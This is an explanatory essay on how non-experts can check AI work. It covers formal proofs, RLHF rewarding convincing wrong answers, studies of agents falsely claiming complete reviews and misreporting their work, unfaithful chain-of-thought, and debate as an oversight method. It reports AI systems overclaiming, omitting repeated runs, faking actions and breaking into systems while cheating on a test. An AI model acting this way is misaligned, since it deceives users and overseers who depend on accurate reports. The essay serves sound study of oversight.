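Even a detailed written proof can differ from the version that Lean checked. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved a form of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and published a written proof and Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the two do not correspond. An AI that has to turn a written argument into code that compiles can succeed by changing the argument. The theorem may then be true and the code valid even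 though the written argument contains a step that does not work.

Careful authors have the same difficulty with single sentences. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. The site has since corrected them.

A reader can ask for an explanation that separates the checked claim from everything else. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss (2026)*, a paper whose proofs AI agents found, is a good model. It lists which results Lean has checked and which it takes from other work, points to a record of how the formal statements differ from the text, and discloses that the human author checked the main definitions. Such a list lets a non-expert tell which sentences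 are backed by a machine check, though these will rarely include the explanation of why the theorem is true.

### Which other work a machine can check

Software is closest to mathematics in this respect, because a program's author can state precisely what it should do and then prove that it does. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, and proved the new version correct for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference (2026)* warns that if the specification is subtly wrong, the bug survives. For example, a banking program can be proved to follow a rule that charges the wrong customers.

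For a study based on data, the nearest equivalent is to publish the data and code so that anyone can rerun the analysis. This exposes arithmetic errors and invented results, but Fukui notes that a machine cannot check whether the researchers measured what they said they measured.

| Work | What a machine can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every step from the axioms to the formal statement | Whether the statement is the intended one |
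| Verified software | That the program meets its specification for every input | Whether the specification asks for the right thing |
| Study with open data and code | That the analysis gives the published numbers | Whether the data are sound and the method suits the question |
| Structural report | The calculations | Whether the readings are good and the diagnosis is right |
| Doctor's choice of treatment | Doses and known drug interactions | Whether the treatment suits this patient |

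The machine check covers less of what could be wrong as you go down the table. An AI could take the engineer's readings and recalculate in a second the movement at each of the house buyer's five gauges. But the recalculation would not show whether someone had fixed the gauges to loose plaster.

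## When the AI explains its own work

A reader can check an AI's summary against page 41 only if someone else wrote that page. Suppose the house buyer has no engineer and instead gives an AI agent two years of gauge readings and 300 photographs, then asks whether the house is moving. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by opening files and running programs. An hour later, it replies that it has reviewed all the material and that the movement has stopped. The buyer's only account of the work comes from the agent that did it.

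The buyer now depends on the AI for the analysis as well as the explanation, and the two are likely to contain the same mistakes. An agent that never opened the June readings will probably not list them as missing. Its explanation is faithful if it matches what the agent did. The best evidence of that is the log, which records the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the results it got. The software that runs agents usually keeps a log, though many users never look at it.

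### How approval can reward looking right

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and the developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. The developers want correct answers, but the ratings measure what looked correct to someone who had only a few minutes to judge.

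The problem is easiest to see with the acceptance rates used earlier for readers. If a model is right with probability *p*, and evaluators accept a share *h* of its right answers and *f* of its wrong ones, its approval rate is

*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The model can gain approval by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose it is right half the time, and evaluators accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so its approval rate is 70%. If it were right 60% of the time, its approval rate would rise to 72%. If it were still right only half the time but evaluators accepted 70% of its wrong answers, its approval rate would rise to 75%.

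In general, an extra point of accuracy adds *h* − *f* points of approval, while an extra point of acceptance for wrong answers adds 1 − *p*. If evaluators can't tell right answers from wrong ones, *h* equals *f* and extra accuracy adds no approval. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, so the model can learn to make wrong answers convincing without intending to deceive. The pressure to do this is weak where mistakes are rare or easy to spot, and strongest on difficult work that the evaluators cannot check.

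In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on people. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and had people judge outputs from before and after training. The 35 people who judged the answers could read the passage and had three minutes per question. The ten students who judged the programs could run the code and had ten minutes per program.

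| Task | What training rewarded | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models became barely more accurate. Each question had only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward, not training itself.

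Training also removed some of the signs that help a non-expert spot wrong answers. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and people noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive.

The models were tiny by current standards, and the evaluators had limited time. But a developer has since given the same explanation. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

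### Reports of work that nobody did

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents tell their users when a job is incomplete. They gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or checking a payments service before its release. All the files in each job fitted within the models' working memory. The test was lenient because an agent got credit for a whole file if a single line unique to that file appeared in its results.

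Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't disclose the gap in another 213, and admitted it in only 152. So if a user received a report that admitted no gap, there was about a 37% chance that the agent had opened every file (366 of 988 runs).

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew the files still needed checking.

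The researchers made the jobs long and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying their rates to all work by agents. They also did not test why models behave this way. Graders may have been unable to tell a finished job from a convincing report of one during training. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, so training never had to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet the three GPT-5.6 models, which came later, claimed or implied a complete review in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

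Evidence from ordinary use is less alarming, but it also shows coding agents misreporting their work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and AI agents with the logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports. Their later results imply that about four in five of the individual claims they could settle were faithful, so a typical bad report was mostly accurate.

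That makes the errors harder to notice. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". In another, an agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and about 12% gave a faulty technical explanation. For example, an assistant agent suggested that a certain audio component might not be receiving sound, and the final report stated as fact that the component produced silence. AI summaries of other people's work can lose hedges in the same way, but here there was no published original to check the report against.

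### Two tests of AI researchers

An author can mislead more easily about research than about a file review, because a truthful description of every experiment can still leave a false impression. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised processors, and asked them to invent a way of training AI models that would beat an existing method. Their results were compared with those of a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable's achieved no improvement.

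Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, so a good score could be due to chance. If a useless change gives scores that average 50 and typically vary by 2 points, the best of ten runs will average about 53. Fable mentioned its repeated runs only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Both also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods built on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a non-expert who checked each sentence might have found nothing wrong.

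*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on honesty. The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected it on both questions. But when the team read the logs and code, it found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their findings look better. The agents had started with attractive claims and dropped them when the results were negative. In five cases, helper agents invented or misreported results, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

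The conclusions were less reliable than the descriptions of the experiments. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could be useful. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Logs would have confirmed that the agent ran its experiments as reported, but only an expert could see that the experiments did not support the conclusion.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, which again reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. The same model had left its repeated runs out of its write-up for Epoch AI. The difference may come from the assignments, since Epoch AI's set a score to beat and the other asked for a publishable paper, but a handful of runs is too few to be sure. Readers should at least be more suspicious of an AI's account of its work when it was told to maximise a number.

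### Why reasoning text can leave out the reason

Many AI systems write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before answering. These steps may not fully show a buyer how the system reached its answer, even though they appear to. The model uses what it has already written when choosing its next words, so the text affects the answer. But calculations inside the model also affect each word, and the text need not describe them. If developers reward only correct final answers, training favours text that helps produce those answers, whether or not it mentions everything that influenced them.

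Researchers test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer by adding something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). The models then picked A more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. Anthropic ran similar tests in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. It put hints in questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

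Results since then vary too much to summarize in one figure. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews one study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study tested only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people. It also cites work suggesting that the reasoning a model writes before answering may be more faithful than the answer the user sees. Faithfulness seems to depend on the model, the task and the form of the reasoning, so a buyer can't assume a result for multiple-choice questions applies to an analysis of gauge readings.

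The hint test also has critics. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses prompts such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by one of the options, and argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If the hint leads a model to look for arguments for option B, and those arguments produce the answer, text that sets out the arguments is incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a lie, but it does not help the reader much, because someone deciding whether to believe B would want to know that a professor's opinion prompted the search for arguments.

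Reasoning text can also expose what a report leaves out. Epoch AI's researchers found in the transcripts that both agents had recognised repeated runs would falsely inflate their scores. Fable described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. An admission in the reasoning text is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but finding no admission is only weak evidence that the work is sound.

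Most users see less than Epoch AI's researchers did. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* points out that products often show a summary written by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing". The paper argues that such text can encourage deference, which in medicine means giving the AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment. Step-by-step language makes a system seem to think. That alone is no reason to rely on it, since most people can think but aren't qualified to calculate a drug dose. Users become likely to defer when the system also seems to know more than they do. In one study the paper cites, some participants who saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts commented that "the model must know something I don't".

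The paper argues from earlier research, reports no new experiment, and accepts that reasoning text does not necessarily increase deference. It advises discouraging people from asking AI systems for the reasons behind their answers. That seems too strong, because a buyer who asks why the agent concluded that the movement has stopped may learn that it compared only the winter readings, and can then look for the summer ones. But it would be a mistake to treat a sensible-sounding answer as proof that the agent made the comparison.

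### Training for solutions that others can check

If approval rewards work that looks right because evaluators can't tell whether it is right, one remedy is to train models to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with primary-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A strong model wrote solutions, and a much weaker model judged whether they were correct. The researchers rewarded the strong model in some rounds for correct solutions that convinced the weaker model, and in others for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They then retrained the weaker model on both kinds of solution so that it got better at spotting convincing errors.

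People with limited time also became better at judging the solutions from the model's helpful role, although they had taken no part in the training. In the approval formula, the method tries to widen the gap between *h* and *f*, so that being right is rewarded again. Models trained only to get the right answer were the most accurate, but their solutions became harder for people to check. Training for legibility, meaning how easily a reader can follow and check a solution, kept only about half of that gain in accuracy.

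Whether a more legible AI is worth some loss of accuracy depends on how many of its mistakes the reader can catch. An AI that is right 95% of the time but whose work nobody can follow may be better for a buyer who will simply accept its answer. One that is right 90% of the time may be better if the buyer can follow its work well enough to catch most of its mistakes. For the house, the legible version might be a table with a row for each gauge and a column for each month, instead of a statistical model that uses the data more efficiently.

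The method has been easiest to study on problems with known answers, and it is unclear how far it extends to open-ended work. The experiment also produced a model that was good at writing convincing wrong solutions, and people got worse at judging those solutions as training went on. Training the checker requires such examples, but a developer would not want to release the model that writes them.

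An honest account can also be hard to understand. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats until their claims were defensible. One reviewer described an agent's paper as "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring" what the agent had done. Each caveat may have made the paper more accurate, but a non-expert could easily have finished it without knowing that the project had failed.

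### When AI systems report their failures

AIs sometimes describe their own work very accurately. *AutoformBench* (2026) asked models to write mathematics in the proof assistant Lean and recorded whether each agent reported success. An independent check agreed with 2,959 of 2,969 reports. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 made no reporting errors, although Opus 5 and Fable 5 were among the models that often claimed complete file reviews in the study by Smyth and colleagues.

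This is probably because Lean immediately shows whether code compiles, which leaves an agent little room for a hopeful interpretation. No such check exists for a claim like "I have reviewed the photographs carefully", so self-reports may be most accurate on work that a machine can check anyway. Even with Lean, the mistakes were not random, since all ten were false claims of success.

Agents can also judge their own work harshly when the task calls for it. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to have a separate copy of the model review each draft as a conference referee would. In 15 rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. Since both papers were bad, this doesn't show the reviewer could have recognised a good one. But it suggests that the buyer will learn more by asking a fresh copy of the AI for the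 three weakest points in the analysis than by asking the original whether it is sure.

### What to ask for besides the account

The buyer should ask for the log first, because it can settle what the agent did. Counting how many of the 300 photographs the agent opened may not take technical skill. Another AI can help check the rest, but it also needs the log to compare with the report. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with its log and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With instructions based on the common types of error, the same model found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct.

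Logs are limited as evidence because they can take a long time to analyse and an agent may be able to tamper with them. Kirgis and colleagues report in their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they spent over a hundred hours analysing their logs. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked actions. A log is much stronger evidence if software outside the agent's control recorded it.

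The raw outputs matter because an agent can report a real number for the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, distinguishes invented numbers from real ones credited to the wrong experiment, measure or run. Searching the log for a number would expose an invented one but not a misattributed one. If the agent reports that gauge 3 moved 0.1 millimetres, the buyer should open the file of readings and check that the figure belongs to gauge 3 and covers the whole period.

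A good result means little until the reader knows how many attempts it took. The buyer can ask how many ways the agent analysed the readings, what each one showed, and why the agent chose the one in the report. If nine methods showed slow movement and the tenth showed none, "the movement has stopped" is a poor summary even if the tenth calculation contains no mistakes. The buyer should check the number of attempts against the log, since the agent's own account may leave some out.

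The buyer can also plant defects, as in the file reviews. Agents there reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. So the buyer could add a photograph of a different house to the folder, or an obviously impossible reading to the June file, and see whether the report mentions it. A mention is good evidence that the agent looked at that file, but not that it looked at the others. The buyer then has to remove the fake and run the analysis again.

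Finally, somebody else should repeat the work. Kirgis and colleagues' agents supplied a script that reproduced every result in their papers, but rerunning a script also reproduces any mistake in the method. A fresh analysis by a different AI that sees the readings but not the first AI's conclusion is a better test, and a fresh analysis by an engineer is better still. If the question is whether the house has stopped moving, another six months of readings may be the most informative check.

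## Having AIs argue both sides before a non-expert

A house buyer who has to decide before another six months of readings come in can try having a second AI argue against the first one's answer and then judging between the two. Researchers call this debate and have studied it since 2018, mainly as a way for developers to supervise AI systems.

### Scalable oversight and how researchers test it

Developers train AI using judgements of its work. Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep those judgements accurate as the work gets too hard for the judges, usually by giving them help from AI. In critique, for example, a second model lists flaws in the first one's answer and a person decides which are real. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the AI on the combined answers so it can take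 on harder questions in the next round. Debate goes further than critique because both sides can reply, and each wins only if the other loses.

To find out whether such a method works, researchers need questions that somebody can answer, although the methods are meant for questions that nobody can. Ajeya Cotra suggested a way round this in 2021, now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that experts can do and non-experts cannot. The non-experts supervise an AI on the task without any help from the experts, who mark the results afterwards. One natural score for a method is the share of the gap between the two groups that it closes:

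(non-experts with AI − non-experts alone) / (experts − non-experts alone).

Suppose buyers correctly interpret 55 of 100 structural reports on their own, engineers correctly interpret 95, and buyers with an AI correctly interpret 75. The AI has then closed half the gap between buyers and engineers.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a very simple method in which people question an AI in conversation. On two hard question-answering tasks, it worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well". *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software. People with little programming expertise direct an AI that writes a program, and an expert who took no part in the work judges the result.

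Sandwiching stops being possible once an AI is better than every expert, because nobody can then grade the results. Developers would have to rely on a method that had only worked when the gap in ability between the AI and the non-expert was smaller.

### How debate shrinks a question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The AIs choose their own answers, so both may give the same one. The hope is that if developers train AIs to win this game, telling the truth will be the best way to win.

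"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, until the first AI points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express passport takes two weeks. A full case for either place would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, covering things like beaches and the weather in February, but the judge hears only one path through it. If both AIs choose their best point at every turn, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a single move by a professional Go player can still learn which of two professionals is probably stronger from the score of one game.

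A judge can settle a dispute about a long calculation by checking a single step. Suppose an AI states the result of a calculation with a million steps and its opponent says the result is wrong. The first AI has to state the intermediate result after 500,000 steps, and the opponent has to say which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about only one step, which the judge checks.

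Irving and colleagues described this in the language of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Write *H* for a judge who can make only quick checks and *q* for the question. The first AI can win if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1,

which means that it has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever its opponent replies, it has a further reply, and so on until the judge accepts its case. A judge who checks one AI's answer alone can settle problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. With a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. It includes problems that could take an astronomically long time to solve directly, provided they need only a moderate amount of memory. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy, since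 real AIs aren't perfect players and people aren't algorithms.

Debate depends on an assumption that "AI safety via debate" states openly: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where that is false, training by debate would teach AIs to lie more convincingly. The paper treats the assumption as something to test for each kind of question.

Irving and colleagues also doubted whether people could follow the debates. In one of their examples, two AIs argue about a proof thousands of pages long, and one claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Because it has named the first mistake, it cannot switch to an earlier one when its objection fails. The argument narrows to an inference about "functors", which the judge has never heard of. Someone with basic mathematical knowledge may still see that the conclusion follows from the statements both sides accept, but could also miss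 a hidden flaw. Irving and colleagues thought it would be fine for a debate to end in honest ignorance, but that successful lies "could be disastrous".

### A debate about the house

Suppose two AIs debate whether the engineer's report shows that the movement has stopped. The first says it does, because page 41 records no measurable movement. The second says it does not, because the readings on that page cover only nine months and the engineer recommends more monitoring. The first replies that nine months is enough if it includes a dry summer, when clay shrinks and foundations are most likely to move. The second points out that the readings ran from October to June. The first cites August readings on page 38, and the second replies that those came from a gauge on the garage. The buyer turns to page 38 and confirms this.

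The buyer was able to settle an argument partly about clay soils by reading a label because both AIs accepted that the readings had to include a summer, and the first had relied on page 38. If the first AI had replied that the clay under this house hardly shrinks, the debate would have moved into soil science. It might then have returned to something the buyer could check, such as a laboratory result in an appendix, or ended with a claim that only an engineer could judge. And if both AIs had wrongly believed that winter readings were enough, neither would have told the buyer that summer readings were needed.

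### Flaws that nobody can find

To win the million-step debate, an honest debater must know at every round which half contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that honest debaters often don't know this. When people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

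Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater argues that the number has no factor below some value *X* and none above it, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. Splitting the claims into narrower ranges doesn't help the honest debater.

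The judge cannot simply side with whoever says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random will miss it 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes or its conclusion would still hold despite a few of them.

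They also explained why an expert who is right can get into this position. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% sure of something, without the expert being able to write out an argument whose every step a layperson can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that a computation that is short for an AI may be far too long to write out in a form that people can judge. An engineer who looks at the cracks and correctly concludes that they come from old movement might need many pages to justify that to the buyer, and could easily make a mistake in them.

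### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the parts of that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover earns rewards by correctly identifying the estimator's errors.

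Suppose an argument consists of 100 claims and both AIs know that exactly one is false, but not which. The estimator can, without contradiction, give each claim a 99% probability of being true and the whole argument a probability of zero. Any claim the prover picks will probably be true, in which case the estimator's 99% was only one percentage point too low and the prover earns almost nothing. The prover therefore loses under these rules, whereas the older rules let it gain from a flaw that nobody could find.

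An honest prover can also lose, because the method guarantees it a win only when its argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable when small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If each favourable study has a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion fails with probability at most 4*ε*, however many studies there are. A chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be right, each with probability *ε* of being wrong, can fail with probability up to 1,000*ε*. The buyer's chain from report to belief has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

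So the method suits a review of many studies better than a long proof, for which a proof assistant is the better tool. When an argument is unstable, the estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, but an honest prover may lose too. That is sensible if approving bad work is worse than rejecting good work. The guarantee is a theorem that assumes idealised players and an honest prover who knows the answer to every smaller claim. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and corrected the error. The corrected theorem shows that hidden flaws need not always defeat debate, but it doesn't show how often real arguments are stable enough.

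### When the debaters know more than the judge

In one small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. With pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The debaters could see the whole image, so they could show the judge the parts that mattered.

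The results of later experiments with text also depended on what the debaters and the judge could each see. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long passages. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not read in full, and debate did help. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got a similar result with AI debaters and both human and AI judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when AI judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

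Both kinds of experiment resemble situations that non-experts face. A buyer who has not read the 60 pages is like a judge who cannot see the passage. Two AIs competing to quote the decisive line may save the buyer a lot of reading. Someone who has read a whole proof without understanding any of it is more like the judges in Kenton's 2024 study.

### People judging AI debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each time, people chose between a true statement and a false one, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a debate, two copies of the model each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. In consultancy, the format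 usually compared with debate, a single copy argued for one of the statements.

| What the judges read or did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant but smaller than it looks. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates individually and the number who were right rose from 38 to 53. If all 92 had guessed at random, there would have been about a 1 in 11 chance of 53 or more being right. The debate group also began about ten percentage points behind the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Afterwards it was nine points ahead, a difference that could easily arise by chance between groups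 of this size. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that debate corrects some mistaken beliefs, but weak evidence about how accurate debate makes people.

Voting seems to help. Carro and colleagues tested it by combining the answers of people who had already judged debates, not by running separate experiments. Accuracy rose by 19.4 points whether or not confident people's votes counted for more. Discussion did not help, as participants who discussed the debate were right 63.0% of the time after reading it and 62.2% after the discussion.

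The questions were short and factual, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them. Arguing both sides might work better or worse for a structural report, which requires weighing several uncertain readings together.

### Why consultancy resembles ordinary use

A person who asks an AI to explain a report usually hears one side. The AI gives an answer and reasons for it, and if the person asks a question, the same AI defends the same answer. Consultancy is the closest to this of the arrangements researchers have tested.

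Carro and colleagues told the consultant which statement to defend, whereas an ordinary AI chooses its own answer. Each statement in a pair got its own consultant, so about half of the consultants were defending something false. An ordinary AI is right much more often than that. The 48.8% therefore measures how well people could tell a right answer from a wrong one when they heard only the case for it, not how often people are right after reading an AI's explanation. On these questions they did no better than chance, and readers of a single explanation in earlier experiments had the same difficulty. Consultancy also made people more confident.

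*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer version, in which the consultant defends an answer it worked out itself. The judges were AI models, and hearing only the consultant's argument made them more willing to approve its answer, whether or not it was correct.

### Whether a judge's confidence means anything

Carro and colleagues found that people who judged a debate were more often right when they were more confident in their verdict. The judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Of all the judgements made after a debate, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0%, and only 27.6% of the judgements, or about 60, met that cut-off.

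Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story, and found the opposite. Accuracy did not rise with confidence, and people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. The study's main finding was that changing only the presentation, not the underlying evidence, moved judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

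The difference may come from the materials. Liu and colleagues used only four stories, while Carro and colleagues used 100 pairs of statements. Accuracy on the four stories ranged from 29% to 72%, so a single misleading story could have made many judges confident and wrong. Only about 52% of Liu's judges were right overall, which left little accuracy for confidence to track. But most of the debates in the detective study deliberately gave one side an advantage in presentation, and an AI trained to win debates might find such advantages itself. The buyer can reasonably prefer a confident verdict to a hesitant one when nobody has tried to exploit the judge, but shouldn't count confidence as evidence when somebody may have.

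### Weaker AIs as judges

Developers need far more judgements than people can supply, so they would like older or smaller models to judge debates between newer ones. Carro and colleagues tried this, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models probably knew the facts already and had little to learn from a debate, while the smallest ones may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

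The researchers also instructed some AI judges to start from true or false beliefs and let them discuss each debate in panels. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who was alone in holding the right belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in holding the wrong belief adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time. This counts against the assumption that lies are harder to defend, although the instructions may have made the false beliefs unusually hard to change. In seven-judge panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed, and discussion improved accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

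Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, and a critic, a second copy of that model, said whether it agreed with each solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden facts to reveal. In three of the five pairs of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Most of the benefit came from catching mistakes. The share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

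In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge summarised its objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues say these judges took the critic's words as testimony when they should have verified them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible and would also apply to people. A buyer who hears "the August readings came from the garage" and believes it without checking is just trusting one AI instead of another.

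A single critique provided nearly all the benefit of a full debate and used fewer resources. Argument after the first objection made no measurable difference.

### Training models by debate

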